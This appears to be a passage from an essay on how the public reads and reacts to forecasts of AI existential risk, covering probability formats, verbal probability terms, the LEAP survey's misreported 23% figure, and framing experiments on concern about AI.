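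Even so, trust is a poor goal for a lesson. In the Undark interview, Dries follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in separating an audience's trust from the trustworthiness a communicator earns. Trust does harm when the communicator doesn't deserve it. A student who trusts AI forecasts less after learning how forecasters produce them may have learned something true about the forecasts.

Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated messages about uncertainty affect trust. Someone who follows the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel could read a dozen sets of AI forecasts in a year. She might come to see revised forecasts as normal, or stop paying attention.

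## How people read and produce probabilities

The 2022 tournament on existential risk included a survey of 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute later showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead. Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million.

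| Median forecast of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The public's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed far more between two question formats than AI experts' estimates differed from superforecasters'. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. When respondents answered in percentages, their estimate was 5%, which is 15,000 times the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). In the other format, their estimate was lower than the chance of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Both comparisons come from the ten examples.

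The institute introduced the new format and the examples together, so we can't tell which of them lowered the answers. The examples may have been anchors, numbers people have just seen and stay close to. But the format could have an effect on its own. Many people think 0.1% sounds tiny but 1 in 1,000 doesn't, although they are equal. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other. An experiment with four groups could separate the two causes by giving each format to one group with examples and to another without.

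People can still give very low answers when asked for a percentage. The public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%. Many respondents probably had no number in mind until the institute asked for one, so it would be wrong to treat any one of the medians for 2100 as what the public really thinks.

Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on experts. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the format affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the other format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 100, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

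Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. The institute named better methods for low probabilities as a research goal in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, but it doesn't seem to have published an answer yet.

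### Percentages and frequencies

A probability's format also affects how people read it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as lower when it is written as "5%" than as "1 in 20". They also see it as lower when the same frequency is written with a smaller first number, as in "1 in 20" rather than "5 in 100".

This appears to be the opposite of the public survey result, where estimates were much lower in the "1 in X" format, but the two tasks differ. A reader who is given a fixed number, such as 1 in 20, may picture the one person who is harmed. Survey respondents choose X and can keep adding zeros until the chance sounds as remote as they feel it is.

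Frequencies are useful below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but "1 in X" figures are hard to compare because a larger X means a smaller risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 263 and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 33, so a hurried reader could easily think the superforecasters' estimate is higher. Writing the figures as "about 4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000" avoids this. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also suggests giving the same number in several formats, so that the reader's impression doesn't depend on any one of them.

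Frequencies are easier to apply to medicine than to extinction. If a treatment kills 5 in 100 patients, a doctor could in principle count them, but there is only one humanity. A writer who uses "5 in 100" for extinction has to ask readers to imagine a hundred equally plausible futures, five of which end in extinction. Weather forecasts are also about single events, and the evidence on whether frequencies make them easier to understand is mixed. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a 2009 experiment in which people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. It also describes experiments in which the choice between the two mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. For example, someone who has to issue a warning when the wind passes a certain speed needs the chance that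 it will pass that speed, not the chance that it will stay below it.

Some surveys explain percentages before asking for them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 0% means an event will certainly never occur, 50% that it is as likely as not, and 100% that it is certain. This explanation may stop people from using 50% to mean "I don't know", but it doesn't help them choose between 1% and 0.001%, which is the kind of choice an extinction forecast requires.

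### What people understand by "unlikely"

Writers often use words to avoid the problems of numbers, but words vary even more in meaning. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Reviewers cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* concluded that each person uses such words fairly consistently, but that usage differs a lot between people. One reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, without either noticing the difference.

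*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies in which people put numbers on probability words. On average, participants took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, though answers varied widely for both. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, so the average reader overestimates such a risk at least a hundredfold.

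Specialists also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecast users' interpretations of "likely" ranged from under 10% to 100%. The forecasters may have been comparing the danger with that of an ordinary day, when an avalanche is so improbable that 10% is high by comparison.

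An AI researcher could reason in the same way and call a 10% chance of extinction "high" because no other danger comes close. A journalist who repeats the word might leave readers thinking of 70%. Similarly, some of the 27% of American voters who called extinction likely in the poll may have meant a probability well below 50%.

Several organisations have tried to fix the meanings of probability terms with official scales, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares some of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. An intelligence analyst would therefore call a 15% chance of catastrophe "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". NATO uses a single term, "highly unlikely", for everything below 10%. That term would cover both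 the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, hiding the difference that the tournament was set up to explore.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people read probability words in IPCC reports. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's interpretations agreed poorly with the IPCC's definitions, and giving them a table that converts the words to probabilities improved agreement only slightly. The ranges that people assigned to different words overlapped, and some people put the words in the wrong order. People also interpreted extreme terms too moderately, overestimating low probabilities and underestimating high ones. If they read AI forecasts this way, people told that extinction is "very unlikely" will think it more probable than the writer intended.

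Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that people often ignore numerical guidelines for words such as "very unlikely". A writer can save them from looking up a table by putting the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", one of the formats that Wintle and colleagues tested. Readers who see both must still decide how much to rely on the number rather than their own sense of the word. If the number is available, the word adds little except an opinion about whether the number is large.

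### Combining several forecasts

How readers combine several forecasts about AI into a single opinion depends partly on whether the forecasts are in numbers or words. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. People typically average numbers, so two forecasts of 60% leave them at about 60%. But when two advisers both called an event "likely", participants tended to conclude that it was "very likely".

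Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describes this effect in forecasts about shares. When two advisers each gave a 60% to 69% chance of a rise, most listeners also estimated 60% to 69%, but when both advisers said "rather likely", many listeners chose "quite likely" or "very likely". The effect also works downwards. Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people towards "quite unlikely", while two of 30% to 39% did not shift their estimates from that range. The cause is unclear. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any single one.

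If the effect carries over to AI, an article that quotes three experts who each call extinction "unlikely" may reassure readers more than any of the experts intended, and quoting their percentages instead would avoid this.

A reader who hears two experts' forecasts can be right to settle on a higher risk than either expert gave, if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose the reader and both experts start from a 1% risk, and each expert then finds evidence that raises her own estimate to 5%. Each expert's odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the reader should multiply her own starting odds by 5.2 twice, which gives about 27:99, or a little over 21%. If both experts only read the same paper, the reader has one piece of evidence and should stop at 5%.

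AI researchers read many of the same papers and hear the same arguments, so several similar forecasts from them usually provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Readers may overlook this. As Strueder and Windschitl note, past research suggests that people often give little thought to whether advisers are independent, although most of that research used numerical forecasts.

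Forecasts that differ are harder to combine. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 5% and 30%. Their mean is 12%, which is the right estimate for a reader who thinks each expert equally likely to have the correct view of AI. Their median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They multiply the three odds and take the cube root, which gives odds equivalent to a probability of 5.8%.

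If the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean falls only from 12% to 11.7% and the median stays at 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.3%. The geometric mean is sensitive to the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which makes sense only if the expert meant that difference. The public survey gives some reason to doubt this, since changing the format and examples moved people's answers by much more.

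Combining forecasts tends to improve accuracy. On the tournament's resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all participants' forecasts beat individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. But a combined number leaves out why the experts differ. If the 30% expert expects superhuman AI within ten years and the 1% expert expects none this century, a reader who sees such AI arrive should move towards 30%, but a reader who remembered only the 12% wouldn't know which way to move. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 also depended on the assumed speed of progress, rising with it from 2% to 10%.

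### Conflicting and imprecise forecasts

The same span of 1% to 30% could also come from three experts who agree with each other, if each of them says that the risk lies somewhere between those figures. Psychologists call the first case conflict and the second imprecision. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, compared how 130 students in New York reacted to each. The students read two experts' projections of sea-level rise in southern California over 50 years, in three versions:

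- In the conflicting version, one expert projected 10 inches and the other 40.
- In the imprecise version, both experts projected 10 to 40 inches.
- In the mixed version, one projected 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40.

All three versions had the same average, 25 inches, and the same outer limits. The students still rated the conflicting version least favourably, and their own estimates were closest to the experts' for the imprecise version. They gave the narrowest ranges for the mixed version, perhaps because its two projections met at 25 inches and drew attention to that figure. Those ranges understated the uncertainty most, even though the experts had described it in more detail.

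Professionals also distinguish conflict between models from imprecision. Benjamin and Budescu cite a study in which insurers tended to charge more for catastrophic risks such as floods when two models conflicted, but more for house fires when the models were imprecise.

AI forecasts contain both kinds of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the institute's monthly panel, attributes roughly half of the total variation to experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and roughly half to their disagreement with each other. A report that gives one number per expert shows only the disagreement, which is the form that Benjamin and Budescu's students liked least.

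A second study by Benjamin and Budescu varied how the forecast ranges overlapped and how evenly they were spread. Readers treated overlapping or nested ranges much like agreement, and ranges that only touched or stayed apart like conflict. When the forecasts were lopsided, readers gave narrower ranges and put the most likely value further below the average. Forecasts of 1%, 5% and 30% are also lopsided, so readers might settle well below the 12% average and underestimate the experts' uncertainty. However, a probability of extinction is a different kind of quantity from the inches of water forecast in the study.

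People don't always want the most precise forecast. They expect an exact figure for a man's chance of living to 80, but would distrust one for "a substantial drop" in unemployment "in the foreseeable future". An extinction risk of 0.38% may look suspiciously exact for the same reason. The decimals come from taking the median of many rough answers, so no superforecaster need have believed the risk was 0.38% rather than 0.4%.

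Long-range figures can also provoke a backlash. In North Carolina, an official assessment projected that the sea would rise 39 inches by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55. Local groups worried about the economic damage campaigned against it, and the government then banned policies that addressed the projection. Benjamin and Budescu blame the backlash on the projection's excessive precision. However, the assessment did include a range, and owners of valuable coastal land had reasons to object to any projection that their land would flood.

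### A share of votes reported as a probability

Readers of a forecast also depend on its publisher to describe the question correctly. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had never given a probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but when the institute published the panel's first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer.

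The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. This was a meta-prediction, a forecast of what other people will say. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the online Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, then showed that the institute had mixed up three questions.

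| Question | Where it appeared | Best answer from an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | Footnote | 36% |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 36% |

The answers differ because the panel could misjudge what happened. In titotal's example, the expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" correctly is then 0.23 × 0.9, about 21%, and the chance that it chooses "rapid" mistakenly is 0.77 × 0.2, about 15%. Together, these give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

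The survey actually asked for a share of people, not a probability. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. No single answer can be right in both futures. LEAP scores the square of each error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 36%. If it scored the size of the error itself, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely future.

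Conversely, if an expert with these expectations understood the question and answered 23%, she must have thought rapid progress only about 4% likely, because 4.3% of 90 plus 95.7% of 20 is 23. The published figure could therefore have overstated the probability she gave to rapid progress more than fivefold.

A share is different from a probability. An election model may predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and still put her chance of victory at 80% or 90%, since a small lead is often enough to win.

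Nobody knows how many experts answered the question the survey asked. The survey described the scenarios over three and a half pages and didn't repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question. titotal reasonably concludes that the answers are hard to interpret under any wording, so correcting the report can't fully fix the result.

The institute has corrected the mistake in its post introducing the panel. The post, updated on November 25, 2025, now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But an automatic summary in the comments on a copy of that post still contains the mistake, giving "only a 23% chance" of very rapid progress.

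The survey asked about the panel because the institute wants to find out who forecasts well, and in 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid. A count of the panelists' votes will settle which forecasts were right. Karger also argued that a question about the group separates an expert's own bias from her forecast. A panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will choose, and the institute can reward him if he is right.

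titotal accepts that some questions need a score, but replies that a single question can't separate the two. If Bob says there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. He may also think that the panel chooses at random. titotal would ask first for the probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and then for predictions about the panel, which the institute can.

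Karger also argued that the mistake didn't much affect the report's results, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that a problem with one of 18 questions doesn't invalidate the rest. But only a few of the questions were about AI progress in general, and the post introducing the panel had cited this result twice. It was also the kind of number people quote without the report's context.

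Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, so anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow". The new wording doesn't resolve this. One of the authors replied that "best match" covers such cases, and that some forecasters thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If people disagree that much about the lowest option, they may also interpret the highest one differently.

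A later survey avoided part of the problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AGI in spring 2026, their answer of 80% was a real probability, but it was the probability of a vote by the panel. An expert asked directly whether AGI will exist might give a higher or lower probability.

### Probabilities and verdicts

These difficulties with probabilities make verdicts look attractive. A verdict tells the reader what will happen or what to think, such as "AI will not wipe us out" or "AI is an existential threat". It is easy to remember and can't be mistaken for a vote share.

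However, a verdict depends on somebody else's decision about how much risk is too much. Suppose a farmer can cover her crops for £100, and a frost would cost her £1,000 if she left them uncovered. She should cover them whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 30% could reasonably announce that he expects no frost, but if she relied on this she would save £100 and lose £300 on average. Her neighbour, whose crops are worth only £200, would be right to leave them uncovered at the same 30% chance. Both farmers can make the right decision if they know the probability, but no single verdict would suit them both.

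For the same reason, people who agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can give opposite verdicts, and a reader who hears only the verdicts will think they disagree about AI. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms may dismiss a 5% risk as unlikely, while someone who thinks one missed warning would be fatal may call the same risk an emergency.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* cites a series of weather-forecasting experiments in which calibrated probabilities improved people's decisions and increased their trust in the forecast. Nobody can check the calibration of extinction forecasts, so a reader has less reason to act on a 5% risk of extinction from AI than on a 5% chance of frost. The AI estimate can still help her compare views and think about precautions.

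People can also misjudge probabilities once they know the outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that the media pay most attention to forecasts after extreme events, which makes skilful forecasters look bad. Suppose 100 disasters each have a 5% chance, and five happen. One forecaster gave 5% every time, and another gave 90%. If people look only at the five disasters that happened, the second forecaster seems better, even though the first gave the correct probabilities.

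| Average squared error (0 is perfect) | Always said 5% | Always said 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The five disasters that happened | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| All 100 cases | 0.05 | 0.77 |

A forecaster who predicts disaster 100 times and is right five times will impress anyone who looks only at the five disasters. Extinction forecasts are judged with the opposite bias, because no one would be left to score one that came true. In any year when people are alive to check, someone who said 0% will have a better record than someone who said 5%, regardless of who understood the risk better.

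A clear verdict with a date is easier to check than a probability because one outcome can refute it. Most public verdicts are vaguer. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed can say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually, as *Forecasting Tournaments* notes. They may also misremember what they meant. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) predicts that forecasters who said "fair chance" will remember meaning a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

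One practical advantage of verdicts is that they usually come with an argument. Karger admits to Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who explain which mechanisms matter. His case for numbers is that people debating AI policy already assume some level of risk, and can't see how far apart they are until they state it. A percentage can accompany an argument, and a reader who has both can judge whether the argument supports a number of that size.

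People who reduce a forecast to a verdict are also likely to leave out the date. In the institute's project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1% and the worried group put it at about 25%. Most listeners would take this to mean that one side thinks AI is dangerous and the other thinks it is safe. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups also made forecasts for the next 1,000 years, covering a wider set of outcomes that included extinction and the loss of more than half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40%, and the sceptics gave 30%.

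## How the framing of AI risk changes concern

Two articles can report the same 5% forecast of extinction but leave readers with different levels of worry if one goes on to discuss layoffs and the other discusses new medicines. Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which the way a writer presents information changes how people respond to it.

### How a frame works

Most people have several opinions about AI but have never combined them into an overall view. If a pollster asks for one, they rely mainly on whatever comes to mind first. Reading about one consideration makes it easier to recall, so it has more influence on their answer.

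Suppose a woman rates AI's effects from −5 to 5. She gives medicine +3, jobs −2 and human survival −5, and these count for 50%, 40% and 10% of her overall view. Her overall view is then 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is slightly positive. After she reads about layoffs, jobs count for 60% and medicine for 30%. Her overall view falls to 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.8, although her three ratings haven't changed.

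Few experiments isolate the effect of framing, because real articles also contain facts that readers didn't know. Someone who learns that AI has already replaced many translators has a good reason to think worse of its effect on jobs, and that reason will still hold next month. If an article only draws her attention to job losses, her opinion may change only until she reads about something else.

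The size of a framing effect also depends on the comparison. Researchers can compare readers of a gloomy article with people who read nothing, with readers of a cheerful article, or with the same readers before they read the gloomy one. Comparing readers of the two articles usually gives the largest difference, because it combines the effects of both.

A definition can also work as a frame. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The two most effective definitions, one of which said explicitly that AI has no humanlike awareness or consciousness, made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient. The institute counted this as better understanding. But a teacher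 who starts a lesson by defining AI as a pattern-finding process moves the class towards what Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool before anyone has argued for it.

### Articles about benefits and risks

A 2025 study in the journal Science Communication used full-length articles. In May 2024, the researchers gave some Americans a mock news story of about 400 words on AI's benefits and gave others a parallel story on its risks. Both stories covered medicine, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

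On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits improved people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the article on risks worsened them by 0.80. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and lowered people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22. The article on benefits had no significant effect on either.

Bad news about AI therefore seems to have had about twice the effect of good news. However, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. That may be why 1,330 people remained in the control group and only 829 and 877 in the other two. If patient readers think differently about AI from impatient ones, part of each effect could come from removing the impatient ones rather than from the articles.

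A single sentence has much less influence. In an earlier American experiment, 58% of people who read no message supported the development of AI, compared with 55% of those who read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and its source. Their 2,142 American participants read a short text about AI and the environment or no text at all. The positive text reported that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative text reported that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland does. Half of the texts credited a scientific source and half a news article.

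People who had read nothing rated AI's environmental impact at 8.5 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The source made a detectable difference to only one measured outcome, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

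People may still care who is speaking. The scientific and news versions differed by only a few words, and the news article was itself reporting research, so readers had little reason to trust one less than the other. No version attributed the text to the head of an AI company, whom most Americans distrust.

The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no detectable effect on them. Worry about one consequence of AI seems to spread to others more easily than optimism does. Readers may have reasoned that climate change affects humanity, but that alone would not explain the difference, because both texts were about climate change.

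All four versions made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants had not previously considered that AI both uses energy and can save it. A drop in confidence can therefore mean that someone has realized how much there is to know, and a teacher who asks students how well informed they feel after a lesson could wrongly conclude that the lesson failed.

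### Statements about jobs, and two months later

Both environmental texts could be true, but each participant read only one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also included a balanced text in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either no statement or one of three attributed to an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, described both sets of possible effects and promised both kinds of policy.

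Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave arguments for their view. They could also sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements.

| Change compared with reading no statement, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
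| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

The balanced statement increased demand for intervention by more than half as much as the pessimistic statement did, probably because even a balanced account of AI and jobs reminds people that jobs are at stake. It also made readers less willing to sign a petition. Teachers can't assume that presenting both sides will leave students unaffected, and perhaps they shouldn't want it to.

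The statements mostly affected people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. This fits the weighting account, since a reminder about job losses should have little effect on people who already have them in mind.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. In the original survey, participants had to answer questions about the statements correctly before they could continue, which should have helped them remember the content. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have masked any remaining effect. If the four groups were about equal in size, the follow-up would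 very probably have detected effects as large as the original ones, but it could easily have missed effects half that size.

### Messages that make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI people thought would lead them to act. They did the study for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked from each set the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

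Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 9% after one about jobs, 8% after one about children and 7% after one about extinction. The extinction message would rank last even though it more than tripled the share of people who signed, and it would also rank last if it had no effect.

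The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote the three messages for each theme. The mental health theme had a low average because of one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people would have picked the theme as best about as often as they picked it as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for existential risk by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. All three explanations are plausible, but the test didn't measure any of them, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge inferring them from research on other subjects.

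The result is compatible with the September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone can be concerned and still see nothing useful to do, or care more about other issues.

People are also poor judges of what will make them act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The experiment's pessimistic statement about jobs didn't change willingness to sign, although jobs were the theme that did best in the Seismic test. The Seismic Foundation's focus groups may explain why. Participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely connected the danger to jobs with politics.

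Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they hope the resulting laws, such as mandatory safety tests and independent audits, would also make a catastrophe less likely. They admit that such a campaign might produce only parental controls for chatbots. This may be sensible political strategy, but it's a bad model for a lesson. A student can sign a petition about children and chatbots without learning why experts disagree over extinction, and a teacher who drops the subject because it doesn't move people leaves that disagreement unexplained.

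### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The Seismic strategy assumes that concern about AI's current harms will help prevent future ones. Some critics of extinction warnings think that concern about future harms hinders efforts to address the current ones. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Today's risks include biased decisions about loans or policing, deepfake pornography and misinformation.

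The worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias is strongest when it concerns institutions. A citizen can care about both extinction and biased algorithms, but a parliamentary committee that devotes its only AI hearing to extinction has no hearing left for bias. Newspapers also have limited space, and research funders have limited money. Extinction makes a better story, too. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make the dangers of AGI easy to talk about, though this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

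Power may further tilt the choice toward future risks. AI companies get to address summits, while people refused a loan by a biased system rarely do, and a company may find it easier to discuss rules for future systems than for the products it sells now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. If so, present harms could go unaddressed even if the whole public worries about them.

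In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract individual readers. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

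Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

| Effect of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
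|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four would probably have looked significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a stricter standard.

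Only one of the numbers in the last three rows is negative, whereas all three would be if extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance. Harms such as job losses may have seemed smaller in comparison with extinction. The effect did not reappear in the larger June experiment, and the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so a small effect is still possible. In February, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction.

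*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as support for the view that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues also fits this view, since reading about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about humanity.

In all groups of the June experiment, participants thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential risks and that AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they were picturing human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 can rate extinction only two points higher.

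The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about long-term AI risks don't make individuals care less about present harms in the short run. They can't show whether those risks draw institutions' attention away from present harms, because a survey participant can rate every danger highly, while a minister who puts one bill forward has to hold another back. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

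*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that institutional evidence largely fails to support the claim that discussing existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. Attention to present harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has grown too. However, the release of ChatGPT drew attention to AI in general, so both could have grown even if discussion of existential risk was holding back attention to present harms. Settling the question would require an estimate of how much attention present harms would have received without that discussion.

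### Fear and hope

Articles about the same danger can also differ in tone. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Johanna reports an experiment from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Twelve hundred Americans read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. One covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

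The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, who read nothing. The share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found this article less credible, which weakened its effect.

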